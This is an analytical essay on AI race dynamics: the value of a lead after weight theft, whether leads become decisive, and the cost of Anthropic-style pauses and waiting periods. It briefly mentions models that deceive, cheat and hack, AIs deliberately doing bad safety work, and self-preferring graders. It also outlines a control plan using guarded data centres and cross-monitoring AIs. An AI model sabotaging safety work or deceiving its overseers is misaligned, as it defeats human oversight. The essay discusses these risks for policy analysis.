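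A real copy would be less useful than that. The follower might need two weeks to get the model running. Part of the leader's progress might be in training methods and data that nobody can recover from the weights, say five months' worth out of the 15. The follower might also have only half the leader's compute, which with λ at 0.5 means that it works at 71% of the leader's speed. The table adds these handicaps one at a time:

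| What the follower gets in mid-February | Leader's effective lead on 1 April | Leader's effective lead on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with equal compute | 30 months | 30 months |
| A perfect copy that works at once | 0 | 0 |
| A copy that takes two weeks to set up | 5 months | 5 months |
| The same, without five months' worth of methods | 10 months | 10 months |
| The same, with half the leader's compute | 13 months | 22 months |

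All of these figures are in months of software progress at the old pace. In the last case, the leader regains its 30-month lead by late September. The theft still helps the follower. Without it, the follower would have been 39 months behind in July instead of 22, because its computers are smaller.

After the theft, the leader also still has the methods it hasn't shared, but a follower can eventually rediscover them, and a spy who stays in place can pass them on. The leader's advantage in compute lasts longer, because nobody can copy chips over the internet. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at about 14%. If each country put all its high-end compute into one project, and λ were 0.5, China's project would work at about 43% of the speed of the American one, even with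 identical software.

The follower also can't undo what the leader did during the six weeks when only the leader had the model. By mid-February the leader may have found and fixed weaknesses in its own security, signed up customers, and spent the revenue on more chips. A stolen model lets the follower start doing the same things, but the leader's systems are already in use.

A follower that can keep copying the leader does much better than one that steals a single model. If it gets each of the leader's advances in full after a month, the leader is never more than ten months of progress ahead, even if the follower has half the leader's compute. Stopping ongoing copying can therefore be worth more to the leader than preventing one theft.

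## Judging whether the lead is decisive

A leader may be years of progress ahead of the follower even after we allow for copying and unequal compute. Whether it can dominate the follower depends on how large the gap gets and whether it stays open long enough for the leader to turn better software into power that outlasts the gap.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile shield that takes two years to build, and the follower has the same design three months later. The leader's software may have been years of progress ahead when it found the design, but the leader still finishes its shield only three months before the follower. A lead is decisive only if it gives the leader an advantage that the follower can't undo by catching up, such as most of the world's chips and factories, or weapons that can disarm the follower before it has built its own.

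### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. Until then, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in the world. Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to dominate the world in this period, but the forces it actually had make that doubtful.

The United States had very few atomic bombs. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123, and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven, none of them fully assembled. By the end of 1948 the country had about 50 bombs and some 60 bombers that could carry them. Crews would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect the bombs and reach a forward base, and would then have had to fly slow bombers through Soviet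 air defences without an escort.

The United States also had no army that could occupy the Soviet Union. American planners thought the Soviet Union could send 120 divisions into Western Europe. They considered defending the region impractical, so they planned to retreat while the bombers attacked Soviet cities.

A committee led by Harmon, an air force general, finished the first systematic study of such an attack, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), less than four months before the Soviet test. The committee concluded that bombing 70 cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control, and that it would make most of the population more willing to fight.

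The United States had a large lead for four years, but it needed longer than that to build enough bombs to use that lead. Mass production began only after the Soviet Union had caught up.

A company that has trained a better AI model can run it on all its chips the same day, while each atomic bomb took scarce material and months of work. But if the leader wants to use its AI to build weapons, it has the same problem the United States had in 1945, and less time to solve it. With research running at ten times the old pace, a five-month lead contains about as much progress as those 49 months, but the leader still has only five calendar months to build anything.

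### From better software to lasting power

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three stages in which AI could speed up its own development. Each stage needs more of the physical economy than the one before.

| What AI improves | Longest delay | Who has power over it | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Owners of today's AI chips and algorithms | 50% |
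| Software and chip technology | About a year to make as many chips as already exist | Also the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new chip factories | Also mining, energy and construction firms in many countries, including China and the Gulf states | 90% |

The percentages are rough guesses and leave out obstacles such as regulation. The last stage is the most likely to accelerate, which is awkward for a leader in software because a software company has the least control over that stage.

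In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about 1,000-fold very quickly and then slows down. Chips and factories improve later, and slowly at first. The follower would match the leader's software long before the leader had built much with it. In another scenario, the software explosion is large enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so the leader could start its industrial expansion while it was still far ahead.

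If both sides begin with the same number of factories and each side's total doubles every D months, a head start of L months gives the leader 2^(L/D) times as many factories as the follower.

| Calendar lead | Factories double every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times as many | 2 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 256 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 256 times | 17 million times |

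(The last figure mostly shows that factories couldn't keep doubling every month for two years.)

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimates that machines and factories would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, a lead of three to eight months gives the leader only a modest industrial advantage. If the follower starts with twice as many factories, the leader needs a year's head start to match it. This matters for a contest between the United States and China because China has a large industrial base.

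The leader could skip most of this delay by using its AI for something that needs no factories, most obviously hacking. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, a government could within weeks deploy a new ability to find security flaws or guide weapons. The essay's example is defensive: with access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

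Hacking is fast, but its effects may not last, since the follower can repair its computers and will soon have equally good AI to defend them. The leader might do better to use hacking to lengthen its lead. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 25%. At that speed the follower needs 16 months to do what the leader does in 12, so a three-month lead would grow to seven months. If the leader can keep up the attacks, it may gain enough time for the slower work of building things, but it would also risk starting a war.

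### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's post describes how a leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by letting its economy grow until everyone else's was tiny by comparison.

This can't happen while all economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, because the ratio between them stays the same. But AI and robots that could do all human work would let a country invest its output in more workers, who would produce more output. Davidson argues that growth rates would then rise as economies got larger. (Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much, as he acknowledges.) The simplest equation for this is

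dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, and k is the same constant for every country. The growth rate is kY, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, everyone else together produces 40%, and the two sides don't trade with or copy each other. The leader's growth rate starts at 10% a year and the others' at 6.7%. In the table, world output at the start is 100.

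| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's share approaches 100% even though its calendar lead never changes. The others reach an output of 60 in year 5 and 120 in year 10, so they are always five years behind. The same happened with two identical AI projects whose progress kept accelerating. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so any real economy must stop following it before then.

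One objection is that when countries trade freely, their growth depends on their combined output, so a large bloc can outgrow a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off and the rest of the world traded together, the rest would start out growing three times as fast and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

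Davidson thinks the leader could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise only makes sense if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current 25% share would be 200%. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

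Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of total output would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it might soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get better terms.

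This reply depends on how quickly the leader can replace its suppliers. In the equation, a country with a third of the output also grows a third as fast. If the leader in the table stayed at a third of its output instead of recovering, its growth rate would fall from 10% to 3.3%, and pulling away would take 30 years instead of 10. The others would have much longer to find a way to respond.

A bloc could also have trouble staying together. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts this problem would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

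After also considering how much other countries could copy, Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely involve the United States and its allies extending their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

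Even then, the advantage might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, it would stop growing and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its share after everyone else had equally good technology. This is the clearest example in Davidson's argument of power that outlasts a lead, but it depends on nobody stopping the leader by force, a possibility he deliberately leaves out.

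A single company would have a much harder time. Davidson imagines one that is alone at the frontier of AI and has somehow acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake it in nine months, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month, since nine doublings are a 512-fold increase. At Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company would be using the much better AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion.

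### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson's argument assumes that the leader's economy keeps accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), of the research organisation RAND, models two blocs and finds that the gap between them can either widen or close. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap until the follower can't restore the balance. The term describes income and doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

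The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they have deployed it, and in their hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The technology gap changes at the rate

φ + λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

The first term, φ, is the head start, meaning outside advantages that help the leader for a limited time. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying and learning. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and the gap widens by itself. The last term represents what the leader learns from using its AI in more of the economy.

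The other two gaps feed back into this one. Better AI is easier to deploy, and deploying it raises income, which the leader can spend on the extra chips it needs to deploy still more AI.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 paths over 20 years, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. He drew most of the other numbers from wide ranges because nobody knows their true values. He counted a path as ending in extreme dominance if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the blocs start equal, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. At that ratio, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much each year as the follower's economy produces in ten.

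The most important number is λ. Its lowest value is −0.30, which Sytsma based on how quickly research becomes obsolete. Its highest value is meant to represent an intelligence explosion:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 a year

The 1.4 is the recent growth rate of software efficiency, assuming it doubles every six months. The 4 means automated research makes software progress four times as fast, so the increase is three times the old pace. The 0.5 is a guess that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI in the model. The 0.25 is a guess that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. If only an eighth remained, the result would be about 0.26.

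Using this figure for λ has two problems. First, it assumes that only the leader has automated its research, which would hold for months, not 20 years, if the follower is close behind. Second, the calculation gives a constant rate at which the leader pulls ahead, about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, whereas λ in the model multiplies the existing gap. When the leader's technology is ten times as good, the gap is 2.3, so the model widens it by about 1.15 a year, more than twice the rate the calculation supports. When the leader's technology is less than about 2.7 times as good, the model widens the gap more slowly than the calculation supports.

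These are the results after 20 years, averaged over fast and slow investment:

| Length of head start | Gap closes over time | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

Of the 4,000 paths, 2,024 reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 of those (96%) involved an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied purely on learning from deployment, because a leader that deploys AI so widely usually runs short of chips before the gap gets that large. On the paths where the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

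The 50% figure depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so it should not be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive on about five paths in eight. Roughly 78% of those paths reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If λ had only a one in ten chance of being positive, the same model would produce dominance on about 13% of paths. The simulation is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions lead to dominance than for estimating how likely it is.

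The model also puts no ceiling on software and holds λ constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that a gap that would otherwise widen forever could settle at a very large but finite size if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind. He also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and does what its owners want, and he leaves out alliances.

### Whether a longer head start changes the outcome

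In Sytsma's model, a longer head start mostly brings dominance sooner. The gap closes on 20% to 22% of paths, whatever the length of the head start. Whether the gap widens depends on the strength of the feedback, not on its initial size. A longer head start makes the initial gap larger, so more paths reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and there is no other feedback. A leader that starts 10% ahead needs a little under eight years to get 100 times ahead. One that starts 21% ahead, which is twice the gap on the logarithmic scale, gets there about 1.4 years sooner. If λ is negative, both gaps close.

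This result follows from the equations, so it isn't evidence that head starts matter little in reality. If software has a ceiling, or if λ is positive for only a few years, a leader that starts further ahead may be able to build more before the follower catches up. The length of the head start can then decide the outcome, because it determines how much the leader can do before the feedback stops.

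The model's head starts also differ from calendar leads. A three-month head start gives the leader three months of extra growth in technology, deployment and hardware, at a logarithmic rate between 0 and 1 per year. At the middle of that range, three months puts the leader ahead by about 13% in each, and 24 months by a factor of 2.7. So comparing the first and last rows of the table doesn't show what would happen if the United States extended its lead over China from three months to two years.

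When dominance occurs in this model, it takes years. A shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years for paths with an intelligence explosion, though some take only three, and about 14.5 years for paths without one. The follower therefore has time to respond if it can tell what is happening.

Sytsma tested this by letting the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. In the stronger of his two policies, "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of hardware for the rest of the 20 years. The table shows the share of 100-fold gaps that this prevented.

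| Cause of the widening gap | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Reinvestment or learning from deployment | 30% | 68% | 93% |

The other policy restricts where the leader can sell and deploy its AI. It prevented fewer than 1% of the gaps caused by an intelligence explosion and at most 19% of the other gaps.

Acting earlier helps most against an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents about 25% of 100-fold gaps if the follower acts early, compared with 12% if it waits for a fivefold gap. A fivefold gap is more than a third of the way to 100-fold on a logarithmic scale. If λ is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, the leader would cover the remaining distance in about two years.

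It's hard to see how China, as the follower, could carry out the stronger policy, since the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would find it harder still. The figures for reinvestment are the most encouraging in the model, but they depend on the follower having a kind of power that the leader is more likely to have.

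### Claims that a short lead could last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's forces were no larger than Iraq's, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

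A two-year lead would be worth 20 to 30 years of military technology only if military research ran 10 to 15 times as fast as before. With a three-month lead, research would have to run 80 to 120 times as fast, and the leader would have to build the weapons within those three months. The coalition in 1991, by contrast, had already built its weapons and trained people to use them.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines, sending huge numbers of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and producing thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. Most of this needs mass production, so his case for a lead of months is stronger for hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, which a leader could use almost immediately. But the hacking would have to disable nearly all of the follower's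 nuclear weapons at once, since a few surviving missiles could still destroy cities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more cautious claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time. He wrote that it was unclear whether this would last, but that because AI can help make better AI, there was "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become durable.

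Amodei's argument depends on the difference in chips. If China got the chips, he expected both countries to have powerful AI, and thought China might then take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. This fits the earlier calculations, where a follower keeps falling further behind if it has far fewer chips than the leader, but not if it has as many. Anthropic goes further in its essay and expects a compute advantage to compound into a durable lead as AI does more of the research.

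People who doubt that the lead would be decisive can point to Britain's near-monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States' dominance in semiconductors, both of which were lost as others copied and improved on the technology. DeepSeek's R1 looked like the start of the same process in AI. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that R1 called into question the belief that American companies' huge supplies of chips gave them a decisive advantage.

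Amodei replied that R1 showed much less than people thought. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, which he guessed was a third to a half of what the major American companies had. It built R1 on a base model about as good as American models 7 to 10 months older. R1 also came out just after companies discovered a new way to train models to reason, when a little computing power still produced large gains. Amodei expected keeping up to become harder as companies spent more on this kind of training.

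Neither side has clearly won this argument so far. The average gap of about seven months is at the low end of Amodei's range, so Chinese companies have neither fallen much further behind nor caught up. Since they have relied partly on American chips and models, their progress is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States managed to cut those off.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that even if two countries had equally good models, one could gain a decisive advantage by deploying them much more widely or having far more hardware. The country with the best AI may therefore not win. For example, China could gain a lasting advantage by building and deploying faster, even if the United States stayed slightly ahead in software.

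Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line after which one side has won for good. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months because it thinks this would let democracies set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from a stronger position. A lead could be very valuable for those purposes even if it fell far short of Bostrom's "complete world domination".

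## Counting what a pause costs the leader

A leader can also use its lead to stop or slow its research while it makes its AI safer. In the simplest case, the leader stops completely, and each day of the pause takes one day off its calendar lead because the follower keeps advancing. This is true before and after automation, regardless of how many chips the follower has.

The progress the leader gives up does depend on automation. Suppose a leader three months ahead stops for six weeks, with a multiplier of 1 before automation and 10 afterwards:

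| | Calendar lead | Progress given up, at the old pace | Effective research lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | falls from 3 months to 1.5 | 1.5 months | falls from 3 months to 1.5 |
| After automation | falls from 3 months to 1.5 | 15 months | falls from 30 months to 15 |

The leader loses half its lead either way. If it pauses later, it gives up ten times as much progress, but its lead also contains ten times as much progress by then.

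Copying shortens the pause a leader can take before the follower catches up. If the follower copies every advance within six weeks, the lead is only six weeks, and a six-week pause uses up all of it. Extra chips allow a longer pause. If twice the follower's compute stretches a three-month lead to eight months, as in the earlier 12-month example, the leader could pause for eight months in total and still end level with the follower.

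### When only part of the work stops

A company that postpones a large training run can keep testing ideas on smaller models, then use whatever works when the run starts. The new model arrives late but is better than it would have been without the delay. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". It makes the delay less of a setback for the company, but it also makes the next jump in ability larger, which is a problem if the delay was meant to improve safety.

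Suppose that postponing a run for six weeks slows the leader's progress by a fifth during that time, a figure invented for illustration. The leader then loses a little over eight days of its three-month lead, instead of the 42 it would lose if its progress stopped completely. Measured at the pre-automation pace, the lost progress is about eight days' worth before automation and about 12 weeks' worth at a multiplier of 10.

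The fraction is probably larger after automation, because the company would have used the postponed model to do its research. If a new generation normally takes four months, the company now has to work with its old AI researchers for five and a half. A follower three months behind then has worse AI than the leader for only six weeks of that generation, instead of three months.

### Anthropic's six weeks

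In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a partial pause in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

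A complete six-week stop would have equaled about the whole gap that public scores show between the top US companies. But Anthropic's research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimates a far smaller setback. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

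The estimate comes from the group's forecasting model, which estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a milestone and when a company will have that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first set the requirement for fully automated coding from METR's time horizons, but now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. In a model like this, one late run should set the company back only slightly, because software keeps improving and the company still has its chips in January.

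Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. It also covers only the delayed run, and Anthropic made other changes at the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment. If those people were a tenth of its research labour (another invented number), software progress would be about 3% slower by Forethought's formula. Over a year, Anthropic would lose 11 days, several times what it loses from the delay itself.

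Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A pause may make Anthropic's customers wait six weeks longer for a better model, which is a long time in a close commercial race, but it hardly delays the arrival of dangerous AI.

Better security could also justify the delay. If a theft would wipe out a three-month lead, giving up three days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that theft by at least about three percentage points. A complete six-week stop would have to lower it by about 50 percentage points.

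### A wait before each model does research

Anthropic's other measure affects research more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A wait doesn't stop research either, since the company carries on with its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put waits of this kind into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Here are their results beside Lifland's medians, which assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff:

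| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland gets his longer delays by assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The medians in both columns also come from very wide distributions.

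The total delay is longer than a single wait because the company always works with slightly old AI, so the loss compounds. In a toy model, research speed is proportional to the quality of the AI, which doubles every four months without a wait. If the company has to use AI that is 14 days old, each doubling takes about 8% longer, and a year of progress takes four weeks longer. With a 60-day wait, each doubling takes 30% longer, and a year of progress takes three and a half months longer. These results are close to Lifland's figures, though a different doubling time would have given different ones.

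If the leader waits and the follower doesn't, the lead shrinks by the time the wait adds to the leader's schedule. A 14-day wait throughout a one-year takeoff would use up about a third of a three-month lead. A 60-day wait would use up the whole lead and put the leader behind, so no leading US company could adopt that rule and stay ahead unless its rivals had to follow it too.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Six waits would delay research by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because research won't stop completely during them. Lifland is less critical and thinks the wait is useful partly as practice, but his group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which slows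 the research itself. Under the compute rule with λ at 0.5, a fully automated company that halved its research compute for a year would lose about three and a half months.

### What safety work can do with the time

An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the problems that matter. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a lot by studying them. A pause shortens the lead by the same number of days whenever it happens, so the leader should save it for when a day of safety work is most useful. The risk in waiting is that somebody steals the model first.

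Safety research done by AI may speed up along with other AI research. But people don't read any faster, a test of how an AI behaves over three months of continuous work still takes three months, and legislatures and treaty negotiations run at their usual speed. For that work, a three-month lead after automation is worth three months.

Take an invented safety programme that needs 20 months of research at the old pace, followed by four months in which people check the results:

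| Speed of AI safety research | Research | Checking by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 20 months | 4 months | 24 months |
| 10 times faster | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 100 times faster | 6 days | 4 months | 4.2 months |

The leader cannot finish this programme within a three-month lead, however much the research speeds up. At ten times the old pace, it can finish half by spending one month on ten months' worth of research and two months checking it. If it instead spent two months on research and one on checking, it would have all 20 months' worth of results, but people would have checked only a quarter of them.

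The main dispute is whether the other three quarters are worth anything. A misaligned AI might do bad safety work on purpose, and a careless one might make mistakes that nobody notices. If unchecked work counts for nothing, the value of the lead depends on how much work people can check, and the progress multiplier hardly matters. Using AI to check AI would help, but the same doubt applies to the checker. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

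Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes one way out, from a plan the AI Futures Project published in July. AIs doing research would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The research AIs would first work on helping people decide how far to trust them. This might work for AI about as good as the best human researchers, but the plan doesn't rely on it for superintelligence. Setting it up would also take more calendar time than a leader with a three-month lead has.

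Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, and calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research "nebulous". His group thinks many years are necessary. If that is right, the US lead over China of seven or eight months is far too short. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the American project uses up its entire lead building a safer model and needs its rivals' chips to recover.

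People who think the remaining problems are smaller will value a few months more highly. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much safety work is left, so the arithmetic can show how many months of lead a pause would use up but not whether the pause is worthwhile.

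### Pausing together

A pause that everyone joins doesn't change the leader's lead. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each is deciding whether to stop for six weeks. If only the leader stops, its lead falls to a month and a half. If only the follower stops, the lead grows to four and a half months. If both stop, or neither does, it stays at three. Each company therefore does six weeks better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a joint pause to a race. This problem is known as a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

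The article was about "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

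*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the letter's full text and the number of signatories at each company: 546 at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3%) and 199 at Google (2%). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought it much too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it at once.

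The AI Futures Project had already gone further. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out earlier that month, is a recommendation and not a forecast. The AI Futures Project imagines that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and that the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains how this would work:

- The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
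- They move the chips into data centres that each side can inspect.
- They raise a limit on how capable AI may be, at the same time and at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts, while AIs work on alignment.

AI companies would also have to publish everything except their models' weights, Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026).

The plan would make leads matter much less. Because methods would be published, the leader couldn't keep its ideas secret for even a month, and being first to reach a shared limit would bring little advantage. A secret project would still be a danger. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The compute rule gives roughly the same estimate. If λ is 0.5, a project with 1.5% of a country's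 chips would take 8 years to complete a transition that would take one year with all of them. If λ is 0.6, it would take 12 years.

Moving too slowly is also dangerous, so the plan stops at 2040. Arms treaties don't last forever, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let a small group train dangerous AI on hardware nobody can track. A commenter on the announcement thought that publishing all research would make this happen sooner. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

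Amodei rejects a halt because AI could cure diseases and because an authoritarian state might build it first. Axios adds an economic objection, that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The plan's supporters reply that even their slow path is extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

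China is the harder objection, because a pause by the United States alone does shorten its lead. Amodei answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways, such as export controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland's group would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. If the United States had an eight-month lead and no other advantage, the talks and the slower research together could use up at most eight months.
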